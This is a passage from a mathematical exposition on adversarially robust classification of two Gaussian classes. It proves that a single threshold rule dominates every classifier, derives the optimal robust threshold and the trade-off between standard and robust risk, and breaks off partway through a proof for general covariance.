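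The repair is to allow a larger family of sets, called universally measurable sets, to which every Borel probability distribution extends. Pydi and Jog prove that this family contains the expansion of every Borel set. They also show that in Euclidean space the expansion lies between two Borel sets, the points less than ε from the region and the points at most ε from it. These two sets differ by a set of zero volume, so all three have the same probability under any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Bungert and colleagues avoid the difficulty by allowing only perturbations strictly shorter than ε, which makes every expanded region open.

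### What dominance still requires

Given a classifier with regions S₊ and S₋, the lemma gives a likelihood-ratio test whose rejection region S′₋ has the same probability under P₊ as S₋ (with a coin toss at the threshold if needed). This test makes no more errors on unperturbed inputs of class −1. For robust dominance, S′₋ must also have no more probability under P₊ than S₋ after both regions expand, and the same must hold for S′₊ and S₊ under P₋.

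The lemma guarantees nothing about a region's probability after expansion. In the four-point example, the regions {1, 3} and {2} both have probability 0.10 under P₊. Under the lemma, {1, 3} is the better region because its power is 0.90, compared with 0.08 for {2}. But the expansion of {1, 3} has probability 1, while that of {2} has probability only 0.20.

A dominance proof must also show that the likelihood-ratio region gains the least probability when it expands. For two Gaussian classes, Dobriban and colleagues derive this from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, under which half-spaces gain the least among all regions of equal Gaussian probability.

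## How does the lemma yield dominance for two Gaussian classes?

The dominance proof combines the Neyman-Pearson lemma with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. According to Latała's *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, Borell and, independently, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved this inequality in the early 1970s.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Let γ be the Gaussian distribution with mean zero and spread 1 in every direction. For every region A and every ε ≥ 0,

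Φ⁻¹(γ(A + B_ε)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(γ(A)) + ε,

with equality if A is a half-space.

The equality can be checked with the half-space of all points whose first coordinate is at most a, which has probability Φ(a). Adding a margin of width ε moves its boundary out by ε and raises its probability to Φ(a + ε). The inequality therefore means that adding the same margin to any region with probability Φ(a) raises its probability to at least Φ(a + ε), regardless of the region's shape or the number of dimensions.

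Other shapes can grow much more. On a line with ε = 0.5, the half-line x < 0 grows from 50% to 69.1%. The interval from −0.674 to 0.674 also starts at 50%, but grows to 76.0% because it has two ends. The two tails outside this interval grow from 50% to 86.1%, because their ends move inwards, where the density is higher.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is named after an old problem about the plane, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes as fencing off a given area with as little fence as possible. The solution is a disc. When Gaussian probability replaces area, the solution is a half-space.

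This inequality gives a lower bound on the effect of expanding a region, while the similar-looking Gaussian shift inequality gives an upper bound on the effect of moving one. Moving a half-space straight outwards has the same effect as expanding it.

Ford and colleagues applied the isoperimetric inequality to the inputs that an image classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of an image when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each colour value. The inequality implies that at least half of the noisy versions lie within −0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 0.23 of an error. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the noise typically has length 5.54, more than twenty times that distance.

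That calculation involves a single error region. A classifier for two Gaussian classes has an error region for each class, and together these regions must cover the input space. The dominance proof needs the Neyman-Pearson lemma to handle this constraint.

### Why half-spaces gain the least

In one dimension there is a short proof. As the margin around a region grows, each of the region's endpoints moves outwards at the same speed, so the region gains probability at a rate equal to the sum of the normal density φ at its endpoints. A half-line with probability p has one endpoint, and its rate is

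I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

This function is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, symmetric about p = ½, and concave, since its second derivative is −1/I. Because it is concave and zero at p = 0, it satisfies I(p + q) ≤ I(p) + I(q).

Now take an interval from a to b. The probability to its left is Φ(a), the probability to its right is 1 − Φ(b), and its rate of growth is

φ(a) + φ(b) = I(Φ(a)) + I(1 − Φ(b)) ≥ I(Φ(a) + 1 − Φ(b)).

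The last expression is I of the probability outside the interval, which by symmetry equals I of the probability inside. So the interval grows at least as fast as a half-line of the same probability. For a region made of separate intervals, we add the rates and again use I(p + q) ≤ I(p) + I(q) to reach the same conclusion. If two intervals meet as they grow, they merge and the bound applies to the merged region.

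Let p be the region's probability at a given margin. By the chain rule, the growth rate of Φ⁻¹(p) is the growth rate of p divided by I(p), and this ratio is at least 1. So over a margin of width ε, Φ⁻¹(p) rises by at least ε, as the inequality requires.

*The Anisotropic Gaussian Isoperimetric Inequality and Ehrhard Symmetrization* (2023) notes that the original proofs for higher dimensions started from a sphere. Paul Lévy had shown that, among regions of a sphere with equal area, a cap (the part of the sphere on one side of a plane) gains the least area when it expands. The lecture notes by Andrews (2010), in *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry*, go through the step from the sphere to the Gaussian. For a random point on a sphere of radius √N in N-dimensional space, the distribution of the first n coordinates approaches γ as N grows.

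The points of the sphere that project into a half-space form a cap. Projection never increases distances, so if a point of the sphere lies within ε of one that projects into A, its projection lies in A + B_ε. If a cap has the same area as the set of points that project into A, then by Lévy's result A + B_ε has at least the probability of that cap expanded by ε. In the limit, the expanded cap becomes a half-space whose boundary has moved out by ε.

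Another proof uses Ehrhard's inequality. Bansal and Nikolov (2026), in *Discrepancy Theory*, picture it by replacing each region A with a half-line of the same probability, which ends at x_A = Φ⁻¹(γ(A)). For λ between 0 and 1, let λA + (1 − λ)C be the set of points λa + (1 − λ)c with a in A and c in C. By the inequality, the half-line for this set ends at or beyond λx_A + (1 − λ)x_C.

Latała derives the isoperimetric inequality by writing A + B_ε as a mixture of A/λ and a ball of radius ε/(1 − λ), and letting λ approach 1. The endpoint of the half-line for A/λ then approaches x_A. The half-line for a ball of large radius R ends at roughly R, so the ball contributes about (1 − λ) × ε/(1 − λ) = ε, and the total is x_A + ε. This derivation needs Ehrhard's inequality only when at least one of the two sets is convex, because a ball is convex. Borell later proved Ehrhard's inequality for all measurable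 sets.

### The dominance lemma

For any classifier of the two Gaussian classes, some threshold c on x·μ gives a rule that dominates it, and the same c works at every radius ε ≥ 0. The proof below follows Dobriban and colleagues, with the half-spaces written out.

Let the classifier have regions S₊ and S₋ and standard errors α = P₊(S₋) and β = P₋(S₊). Suppose first that both errors lie strictly between 0 and 1. We call x·μ/‖μ‖ the position of the input x. As before, it is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean ‖μ‖ for class +1 or −‖μ‖ for class −1.

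Replace S₋ by the half-space H₋ of all inputs with position at most a, and choose a so that the two have the same probability under P₊:

Φ(a − ‖μ‖) = α, which gives a = ‖μ‖ + Φ⁻¹(α).

In the same way, replace S₊ by the half-space H₊ of all inputs with position at least b, and match the probabilities under P₋:

Φ(−b − ‖μ‖) = β, which gives b = −‖μ‖ − Φ⁻¹(β).

P₊ and P₋ are copies of γ with their centres moved to μ and −μ, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to each of them. It gives

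P₊(H₋ + B_ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε) ≤ P₊(S₋ + B_ε),
P₋(H₊ + B_ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + ε) ≤ P₋(S₊ + B_ε).

Each half-space is now at least as good as the region it replaces. But the construction treats the two classes separately, so it may leave a gap between the half-spaces. If a were smaller than b, inputs with positions between a and b would belong to neither half-space. A classifier must still label these inputs, and either label would extend one of the error regions beyond its half-space.

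With ‖μ‖ = 1, for example, no classifier has errors of 10% on both classes, because the smallest possible β at a level of 10% is 23.6%. Such errors would give a = −0.28 and b = 0.28, a gap of 0.56.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma rules out a gap in every case. H₋ is the rejection region of a likelihood-ratio test with level α, so it has at least as much power as S₋:

P₋(H₋) ≥ P₋(S₋) = 1 − β.

Since P₋(H₊) = β, the probabilities of H₋ and H₊ under P₋ add up to at least 1. Two half-spaces that face in opposite directions and leave a gap between them would have a total below 1. Hence b ≤ a. The formulas for a and b lead to the same conclusion, because

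a − b = Φ⁻¹(α) + Φ⁻¹(β) + 2‖μ‖,

and the trade-off inequality for unperturbed inputs states exactly that this is not negative.

Finally, pick any number s from b to a, and answer −1 when the position is at most s and +1 when it is greater. The new region S′₋ lies inside H₋, and S′₊ lies inside H₊. Expanding both members of such a pair by the same margin keeps one inside the other, so

P₊(S′₋ + B_ε) ≤ P₊(H₋ + B_ε) ≤ P₊(S₋ + B_ε),
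P₋(S′₊ + B_ε) ≤ P₋(H₊ + B_ε) ≤ P₋(S₊ + B_ε).

These are the two inequalities that define dominance, and setting ε = 0 gives the corresponding ones for standard errors. In the notation of the statement, c = s‖μ‖.

Setting s = a keeps the original level and reduces β as far as possible, which is how the Neyman-Pearson lemma is usually applied. Setting s = b keeps β and reduces α instead. Values in between split the improvement between the classes.

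The remaining cases are α = 0 and β = 0. If α = 0, then S₋ has zero volume, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere. The classifier then errs on class −1 with probability 1, so the rule that always answers +1 does at least as well. The same reasoning applies to β = 0 and the rule that always answers −1. These two constant rules correspond to infinite thresholds.

### A classifier with two boundaries

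Let x be a single number with μ = 1, and consider a classifier that answers +1 only when x lies between 0 and 3. It answers −1 above 3, where class +1 is far more likely. Its standard errors are

α = Φ(−1) + Φ(−2) = 0.1814 and β = Φ(4) − Φ(1) = 0.1586.

An adversary with ε = 0.5 can spoil the class +1 inputs below 0.5 or above 2.5, and the class −1 inputs between −0.5 and 3.5. The robust errors are therefore

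Φ(−0.5) + Φ(−1.5) = 0.3753 and Φ(4.5) − Φ(0.5) = 0.3085.

The half-line that replaces S₋ ends at a = 1 + Φ⁻¹(0.1814) ≈ 0.0900, and the half-line that replaces S₊ begins at b = −1 − Φ⁻¹(0.1586) ≈ 0.0001. Any threshold in the overlap between b and a does at least as well as the original classifier on all four errors. A threshold of exactly 0 is slightly below the overlap. It corrects the original classifier's errors above 3 but mislabels the few class −1 inputs there that the classifier had labelled correctly, which raises the error on class −1 by about 0.003 of a percentage point.

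The table compares the classifier with the threshold 0.05 at four radii.

| Radius ε | Error on +1, interval [0, 3] | Error on +1, threshold 0.05 | Error on −1, interval [0, 3] | Error on −1, threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1% | 17.1% | 15.9% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 32.6% | 30.9% | 29.1% |
| 1 | 65.9% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 70.9% | 69.1% | 67.4% |

At ε = 1.5, the adversary can make the interval classifier misclassify every class +1 input, because every point between 0 and 3 lies within 1.5 of an endpoint.

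For the earlier classifier that outputs −1 only between −2 and 0, the same formulas give a ≈ −0.006 and b ≈ −0.525. This is why the threshold −0.01 dominates that classifier and the threshold 0 does not.

### One threshold for every radius

The numbers a and b depend only on α, β and ‖μ‖, not on the radius ε, so the rule still dominates if someone chooses the threshold without knowing how strong the adversary will be. The lemma also does not need the assumption that ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, which Dobriban and colleagues make because they calculate the best threshold for a given ε.

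For a random input of class +1, the robust error at radius ε is the probability that the nearest point classified as −1 lies within ε. If this probability is no larger for the threshold rule than for the original classifier at any ε, then the median distance to the nearest such point is at least as large for the threshold rule, and so are the average and every other percentile. An adversary whose radius varies at random from one input to the next also does no better against the threshold rule than against the original classifier.

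A more complicated classifier also has no advantage when objectives are combined, for example in a weighted sum of the standard risk and the robust risk, or of the robust risks at several radii. For any classifier, there is a single threshold rule that is at least as good on every term of the sum.

More thresholds work if the errors are compared only at a single positive radius. For the interval classifier at ε = 0.5, any threshold from about 0 to 0.18 keeps both robust errors at or below the original ones. At ε = 0, the range is about 0 to 0.09, which lies inside the first range. The same containment holds for every classifier, because the isoperimetric inequality makes each robust error grow at least as fast as that of the matching half-space. A threshold that keeps both errors at or below the original ones at ε = 0 therefore does so at every positive radius.

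### Any number of dimensions

Dobriban and colleagues write their proof for one dimension and reduce the general case to it by projecting onto the line through the two centres. However, an arbitrary region in many dimensions has no counterpart on that line, since the projections of S₊ and S₋ may both cover the whole line. The proof above avoids this problem by using only the original regions' probabilities before and after expansion, which the isoperimetric inequality bounds in any dimension. It describes only the half-spaces by their position.

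The direction of the half-spaces is important too. A round Gaussian looks the same from every side, so the isoperimetric inequality is equally satisfied with half-spaces that face any way at all. The Neyman-Pearson lemma is what singles out μ. Suppose the half-spaces were perpendicular to a direction at an angle θ to μ. Along that direction, the class centres are only 2‖μ‖cos θ apart, and the overlap would have width

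Φ⁻¹(α) + Φ⁻¹(β) + 2‖μ‖cos θ.

This can be negative. For example, if ‖μ‖ = 1, the lowest error a classifier can have on both classes equally is 15.87%. For a classifier with that error, the two half-spaces at θ = 60° would leave a gap of width 1. The half-spaces meet exactly when their boundaries are perpendicular to μ.

### When is the threshold rule strictly better?

The half-spaces H₋ and H₊ touch without overlapping only if the classifier lies on the trade-off curve for unperturbed inputs and is therefore a threshold rule except on a set of probability zero. For any other classifier with errors strictly between 0 and 1, the overlap has positive width, and a threshold strictly inside it makes both errors strictly smaller at every radius.

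The exception for sets of probability zero matters with an adversary, because adding even a single point to S₋ can raise the robust error. If a threshold rule is changed to also output −1 at one isolated point far into the +1 side, the original rule dominates the changed one, with strictly lower robust error on class +1 for every positive ε.

According to Mossel and Neeman (2015), in *Robust Dimension Free Isoperimetry in Gaussian Space*, Ehrhard showed that only half-spaces achieve equality in the isoperimetric inequality among sufficiently regular sets, meaning that only they have the smallest possible boundary measure for their probability, and Carlen and Kerce extended this to all measurable sets 15 years later. Mossel and Neeman show that if the boundary measure of a set exceeds the minimum by δ, the set differs from some half-space by a probability of at most C/√(log(1/δ)), where C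 is the same in every dimension. This bound shrinks very slowly as δ goes to zero. An earlier bound of order √δ shrinks much faster, but its constant depends on the dimension in an unknown way.

Dobriban and colleagues use results of this kind to study nearly optimal classifiers. They consider one-dimensional data and decision regions made of intervals that are longer than 2ε and have endpoints in a bounded range. Their theorem bounds the robust risk from below by the smallest standard risk plus a term that grows with the square of each region's distance from the nearest half-line. They conclude that a classifier whose robust risk is close to the smallest standard risk must be close to a threshold rule.

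The condition is hard to meet. Even the best threshold rule has a robust risk above the smallest standard risk, by an amount roughly proportional to ε when ε is small, and the extra term in the bound is also roughly proportional to ε. Reducing ε alone therefore does not force the regions towards half-lines. The theorem is most informative when the classes are far apart and very few inputs lie near the boundary. The dominance lemma has no such restriction, but it shows only that some threshold rule is better, not how far the original classifier is from that rule.

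### The robust trade-off curve

Write α_ε = P₊(S₋ + B_ε) and β_ε = P₋(S₊ + B_ε) for the robust errors of a classifier. Applying the isoperimetric inequality once to each class and then the trade-off inequality for unperturbed inputs gives

Φ⁻¹(α_ε) + Φ⁻¹(β_ε) ≥ Φ⁻¹(α) + Φ⁻¹(β) + 2ε ≥ −2(‖μ‖ − ε).

A threshold rule at position s has α_ε = Φ(s + ε − ‖μ‖) and β_ε = Φ(−s + ε − ‖μ‖). Adding the two values of Φ⁻¹ cancels s and gives exactly −2(‖μ‖ − ε), so threshold rules attain the bound. The smallest robust error on class −1 for a given robust error on class +1 is therefore

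β_ε = Φ(−2(‖μ‖ − ε) − Φ⁻¹(α_ε)).

This is the trade-off curve for unperturbed inputs with ‖μ‖ − ε in place of ‖μ‖. The adversary makes the problem exactly as hard as if each class centre had moved a distance ε towards the other. This observation leads to a proof that does not use isoperimetry. The table shows the effect for ‖μ‖ = 1.

| Robust error on class +1 | Smallest error on −1, ε = 0 | Smallest error on −1, ε = 0.25 | Smallest error on −1, ε = 0.5 |
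|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.8% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 36.1% | 55.8% | 74.0% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 41.4% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 12.3% | 25.5% | 43.7% |

The two steps in the derivation also show where a classifier loses performance. For the interval classifier at ε = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(α_ε) + Φ⁻¹(β_ε) is −0.82, which is 0.18 above the bound of −1. About half of this excess exists even without an adversary, because the classifier gives the less likely answer above 3. The other half arises when S₋ expands, because S₋ has a boundary at 3 as well as at 0 and the adversary can push inputs across both.

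If ε equals ‖μ‖, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so α_ε + β_ε is at least 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves a sum of exactly 1.

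## What is the best robust classifier, and what does robustness cost?

For every classifier of the two Gaussian classes, some threshold rule has equal or lower robust risk. The best threshold rule is therefore the best robust classifier of any kind, and finding it requires choosing only one number, the threshold.

### The optimal threshold

Consider the rule that answers +1 when the position x·μ/‖μ‖ exceeds s. From the robust errors of a threshold rule, its robust risk is

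R_rob(s) = π·Φ(s − m) + (1 − π)·Φ(−s − m), where m = ‖μ‖ − ε.

This is the rule's standard risk with ‖μ‖ reduced to m. So if ε < ‖μ‖, the best robust threshold is the ordinary Bayes threshold for two Gaussians centred at distance m from the origin.

To find it, set the derivative of R_rob(s) to zero. With φ for the normal density, this gives

π·φ(s − m) = (1 − π)·φ(s + m).

Taking logarithms leaves 2ms = q, where q = ln((1 − π)/π) is the log-odds of class −1. The best threshold is

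s = q/(2m) = q / (2(‖μ‖ − ε)).

The risk falls as s approaches this value from below and rises beyond it, so the solution is the minimum. Dobriban and colleagues write the same rule in terms of x·μ: answer +1 when x·μ·(1 − ε/‖μ‖) exceeds q/2. The smallest robust risk that any classifier can have is

R*_rob = π·Φ(q/(2m) − m) + (1 − π)·Φ(−q/(2m) − m).

At ε = 0 the rule is the Bayes classifier, with its threshold at q/(2‖μ‖). An adversary changes the best threshold in the same way as dividing q by 1 − ε/‖μ‖, which is equivalent to making the common class more common. For example, if ε is half of ‖μ‖, q effectively doubles, so when class −1 is 4 times as common as class +1, the best robust rule is the one that would be best without an adversary if class −1 were 16 times as common.

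### An example with a rare class

Let ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the values that Dobriban and colleagues use in their illustration. Then q = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the Bayes threshold is 0.69 and the robust threshold is 1.39.

| Rule | Error on +1 | Error on −1 | Standard risk | Robust error on +1 | Robust error on −1 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 (Bayes) | 37.9% | 4.5% | 0.112 | 57.7% | 11.6% | 0.208 |
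| Threshold 1.39 (robust) | 65.0% | 0.9% | 0.137 | 81.2% | 3.0% | 0.186 |
| Always −1 | 100% | 0% | 0.200 | 100% | 0% | 0.200 |

Against this adversary, the Bayes classifier does worse than a rule that ignores its input and always answers −1. The best robust classifier does better than both, but it improves on the constant rule by only 0.014.

The threshold moves because the adversary changes which inputs a small shift in the threshold affects. Without an adversary, these are the inputs at the threshold itself, where the two weighted densities are equal. With an adversary, they are the class +1 inputs half a unit above the threshold and the class −1 inputs half a unit below it. At a threshold of 0.69, the weighted density of those class −1 inputs is exactly twice that of the class +1 inputs, so raising the threshold slightly prevents two errors for every one it causes. Raising it further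 continues to help until it reaches 1.39.

Robustness raises the error on unperturbed inputs from 37.9% to 65.0% for the rare class, +1, and lowers it for the common class. The robust threshold lies beyond the centre of class +1, so the best robust classifier misclassifies a typical input at that centre.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs also raises the threshold, because it makes the classes harder to tell apart. Dobriban and colleagues calculate how much noise makes the noisy problem exactly as hard as the adversarial one, a standard deviation of about 1.73 in this example. They conclude that the Bayes classifier for the noisy data is the optimal robust classifier, which is true only after rescaling the inputs. On the original scale, that much noise puts the threshold at 2.77 instead of the correct 1.39, which requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.

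### The frontier between the two risks

Each classifier can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its standard risk and its robust risk. The frontier consists of the points where no classifier can lower one risk without raising the other. For any classifier, some single-threshold rule matches or beats it on both risks, so threshold rules are enough to trace the frontier.

In the example, as the threshold increases, the standard risk falls until 0.69 and then rises, while the robust risk falls until 1.39 and then rises. Raising a threshold below 0.69 or lowering one above 1.39 reduces both risks, so the frontier consists of the thresholds from 0.69 to 1.39.

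A small move away from the Bayes threshold barely raises the standard risk, which is flat at its minimum, while the robust risk is already falling there. A threshold of 1, for example, has a standard risk of 0.118 and a robust risk of 0.192. Compared with the Bayes classifier, it achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in robust risk with one quarter of the full increase in standard risk.

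If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the best threshold is 0 at every radius below ‖μ‖. The Bayes classifier then minimises both standard and robust risk, and the frontier shrinks to a single point. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the adversary still raises the best classifier's risk from 0.159 to 0.309, but achieving this minimum robust risk requires no loss of standard accuracy.

The next table shows how the conflict depends on the class proportions, again for ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

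| Share of class +1 | Bayes threshold | Robust threshold | Standard risk, Bayes | Standard risk, robust | Robust risk, Bayes | Robust risk, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.112 | 0.137 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.122 | 0.099 |

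Dobriban and colleagues describe the trade-off as one that grows with imbalance. The distance between the thresholds does grow without limit, but the increase in standard risk is largest at π = 20% in this table and smaller at 10%. The increase must eventually shrink as π falls, because always answering −1 has a robust risk of π, so neither the standard nor the robust risk of the best robust classifier can exceed π. At π = 10%, that classifier is already close to always answering −1, and gives a robustly correct answer for fewer than 5% of class +1 inputs.

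The conflict comes from weighting each class's error rate by how common the class is. If the two error rates counted equally regardless of π, a threshold of 0 would be best both with and without the adversary.

### Larger and mixed perturbations

As ε approaches ‖μ‖, the best threshold for unequal classes goes to infinity. With π = 0.2 and ‖μ‖ = 1, it is 2.77 at ε = 0.75 and 6.93 at ε = 0.9. When ε reaches ‖μ‖, any classifier's robust errors on the two classes add up to at least 1, so its robust risk is at least the smaller of π and 1 − π. Always predicting the more common class achieves this bound and remains optimal at any larger radius.

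With equally common classes and ε = ‖μ‖, every threshold has a robust risk of one half. Beyond that radius, minimizing standard risk conflicts with minimizing robust risk, even though the classes are balanced. At ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 1.5, the Bayes classifier has a standard risk of 0.159 and a robust risk of 0.691, whereas a constant classifier has 0.5 for both. The frontier then consists of all thresholds from 0 to infinity.

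A threshold rule is also optimal when the radius varies, or when the aim is to minimise a weighted sum of risks at several radii. If every radius is below ‖μ‖, the best s is the only solution of

E[exp(−m²/2)·(π·exp(sm) − (1 − π)·exp(−sm))] = 0,

where m = ‖μ‖ − ε and the average E is over the radii, in proportion to their weights. (Dobriban and colleagues' statement of this equation has a plus sign between the two terms, but their derivation gives the minus sign.) The left side increases with s, so the solution is easy to find numerically.

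In the example with π = 0.2, the best threshold is about 0.98 when the standard risk and the robust risk at ε = 0.5 have equal weight. Changing the weights moves the best threshold along the frontier, and every threshold between 0.69 and 1.39 is best for some choice of weights.

These calculations take the distributions as known. Learning the classifier from data has a further cost, which Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, worked out for equally common classes. From n labelled examples in d dimensions, their method achieves a robust risk that exceeds the optimum by an amount of order

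r·exp(−r²/8)·d/n, where r = 2(‖μ‖ − ε) in the present model.

They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than lower-order terms in r. If ‖μ‖ = 3, raising ε from 0 to 1 multiplies the expression by about eight, so matching the original excess takes about eight times as many examples.

### Is every nearly optimal classifier nearly a half-space?

When ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, the best robust classifier is unique, apart from changes on a set of probability zero. Only threshold rules can be optimal, and only one threshold minimises the robust risk.

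Uniqueness also matters for training, which usually minimises a convex loss instead of the number of errors. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) relates uniqueness to whether minimising such a loss also minimises the robust risk. In one example, a mixture of two Gaussians on a line, minimising the loss also minimises the robust risk when ε is small compared with the distance between the means.

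Uniqueness does not rule out a very different classifier whose robust risk is only slightly higher. The theorem of Dobriban and colleagues on nearly optimal classifiers in one dimension addresses this possibility. Let the intervals that make up S₊ and S₋ be longer than 2ε, with endpoints between −M and M. Write R_Bay for the smallest standard risk. Let λ₋ be the probability, under P₊, of the inputs on which S₋ differs from the nearest half-line, and define λ₊ in the same way for S₊ under P₋. Then

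R_rob ≥ R_Bay + cτ·[π·λ₋² + (1 − π)·λ₊²], with τ = ε·exp(−(M + μ)ε − ε²/2),

where c is a constant.

The proof starts from the boundary measure of a region, which on a line is the sum of the normal density at its endpoints. Expanding a region by ε adds at least τ times this amount to its probability. The boundary measure is what a half-line of equal probability would have, plus a surplus. Averaging over the classes gives

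R_rob ≥ R_std + τ·(half-line part) + τ·(surplus).

The surplus is at least c times the squared distance from the nearest half-line. Dobriban and colleagues then discard the half-line part, which is positive, and replace R_std by R_Bay, so their bound starts from the smallest standard risk rather than the optimal robust risk.

In the example with π = 0.2, setting M = 1.39 makes the permitted range just wide enough to include the best threshold and gives τ of about 0.134. The constant c cannot exceed 3.3, because the interval that holds the middle third of a normal distribution has a surplus of 0.364 and lies at a distance of one third from the nearest half-line.

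Intervals are a natural test. De Castro (2010), in *Quantitative Isoperimetric Inequalities on the Real Line*, proved that intervals or their complements have the smallest boundary measure among regions of given probability and given distance from a half-line of equal probability. If a classifier has two boundaries, one of its regions is an interval and the other is the complement, and neither λ₋ nor λ₊ can exceed one third. The theorem's lower bound is then at most

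0.112 + 3.3 × 0.134 × 1/9 ≈ 0.161.

But every classifier has a robust risk of at least 0.186, so for classifiers with two boundaries in this range, the theorem adds nothing to what dominance already guarantees.

The justification of c also has a gap. Dobriban and colleagues call c universal and cite a theorem by Cianchi, Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli, but as Mossel and Neeman state that theorem, its constant may depend on the region's probability and on the dimension. *Sharp dimension free quantitative estimates for the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* (Barchiesi, Brancolini and Julin, 2014) fills the gap by proving a bound with an explicit constant, which implies that c = 0.0027 works for every region in every dimension. With that value, the theorem's bound in the example barely exceeds R_Bay.

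### Measuring from the optimal robust risk

Comparing a classifier's robust risk with the optimum, R*_rob, is more useful. Dan and colleagues call the difference the classifier's excess risk.

One lower bound on the excess comes from limiting the adversary to a single move, which shifts every input by ε straight towards the centre of the other class. This restricted adversary cannot cause more errors than the full one, and against the best threshold rule it causes exactly as many. The problem is then ordinary classification of the shifted classes, whose densities are p′₊ and p′₋. If D is the set of inputs on which a classifier disagrees with the best robust rule, its excess risk is at least

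∫_D |π·p′₊(x) − (1 − π)·p′₋(x)| dx.

The two weighted densities are equal on the best boundary, and their difference becomes a larger share of their sum further away. A classifier that disagrees with the best one on a given proportion of the shifted inputs therefore adds the least robust risk if the disagreements lie in a strip around that boundary. In the example, a classifier that disagrees on 10% of the shifted inputs has a robust risk of at least 0.197, compared with the optimum of 0.186.

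For a small proportion η, the smallest possible excess is about

m·η²/(4f),

where f is the density of the shifted inputs' positions at the best boundary. This is about 1.16·η² in the example, so a classifier within 0.001 of the optimal robust risk can disagree with the best rule on at most about 3% of the shifted inputs. The argument works in every dimension and for regions of any shape. It also shows that a nearly optimal classifier must be close to the best half-space in particular. If the classes are equally common, the guarantee weakens as ε approaches ‖μ‖, because m goes to zero.

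However, this bound can leave out most of the excess risk that an extra boundary adds. Suppose x is a single number and a classifier outputs +1 only between 1.39 and 4. Its excess risk is 0.00124, but the bound gives only 0.00004. The bound is too low because the restricted adversary always moves class +1 inputs to the left, away from the boundary at 4, while the real adversary can push those near 4 across it.

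Stability results for Gaussian expansion do account for such boundaries. In two or more dimensions, Barchiesi and Julin (2016), in *Robustness of the Gaussian Concentration Inequality and the Brunn-Minkowski Inequality*, proved that every region A with Gaussian probability Φ(a) satisfies

γ(A + B_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε) + K·ε·ρ(A)².

ρ(A) is the probability of the inputs on which A differs from the closest half-space with the same probability as A. K is positive and depends only on a and ε, not on the dimension. The exponent 2 on ρ(A) is the best possible.

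Replacing the isoperimetric inequality with this in the dominance proof improves the result for each class separately. The robust error on class +1 exceeds that of the dominating threshold rule by at least K·ε·ρ(S₋)², with the probabilities in ρ taken under P₊, and the corresponding bound holds for class −1. Averaging the two bounds gives a lower bound on the excess over R*_rob, with no conditions on the number, length or location of the pieces that make up the regions.

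The known value of K is far too small for practical use. For a region with probability one half and ε = 0.5, the constants in Barchiesi and Julin's paper give K·ε ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Barchiesi and Julin say that their constant is not optimal and that they do not know the best dependence on a and ε.

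## Can the result be proved without isoperimetry, and for other kinds of perturbation?

For two round Gaussian classes, a Euclidean adversary makes the problem exactly as hard as if each class centre had moved ε towards the other. A second proof of optimality starts from this fact and uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma and some convex geometry instead of an isoperimetric inequality. It also covers other kinds of perturbation, such as changes to an image that are limited separately for each colour value. Dobriban and colleagues credit the method to Dan and colleagues, who present their theorem as a simplified form of one that Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal published in 2019 and proved with optimal transport.

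### An adversary with a single move

Let B be the set of permitted perturbations. The proof assumes that B is closed, convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its members) and symmetric (if it contains δ, it also contains −δ). The ball of any norm satisfies all three conditions.

Now fix one δ in B and consider a weaker adversary, who subtracts δ from every input of class +1 and adds δ to every input of class −1. As in the earlier bound on excess risk, this adversary cannot cause more errors than the full one, so

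P₊(S₋ + B) ≥ P₊(x − δ lies in S₋),
P₋(S₊ + B) ≥ P₋(x + δ lies in S₊).

The right-hand sides are error rates, without an adversary, on a shifted pair of classes centred at μ − δ and −(μ − δ). A classifier's robust risk is therefore at least its standard risk on the shifted pair, which is at least the smallest standard risk any classifier can have there.

Every δ in B gives such a bound, but some bounds are much better than others. For example, suppose the classes are round, with ‖μ‖ = 1 and equal proportions, and the adversary is Euclidean with ε = 0.5. Shifting each centre by 0.5 straight towards the other shows that every classifier has a robust risk of at least 30.9%. A shift of 0.25 in the same direction gives a bound of only 22.7%. A shift of 0.5 at right angles to μ gives 13.2%, which is useless because the risk is at least 15.9% even without an adversary.

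### The proof for any covariance

Let the classes follow N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ), where Σ is any invertible covariance matrix. How hard it is to tell the shifted pair apart depends on the distance between the centres relative to the spread of the data. The best lower bound comes from the shift that makes this distance smallest. So let z be the member of B that minimises

(μ − δ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − δ),

and let m be the square root of the minimum. Exactly one z does this, because B is closed and convex. Suppose for now that m is positive, and define

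w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

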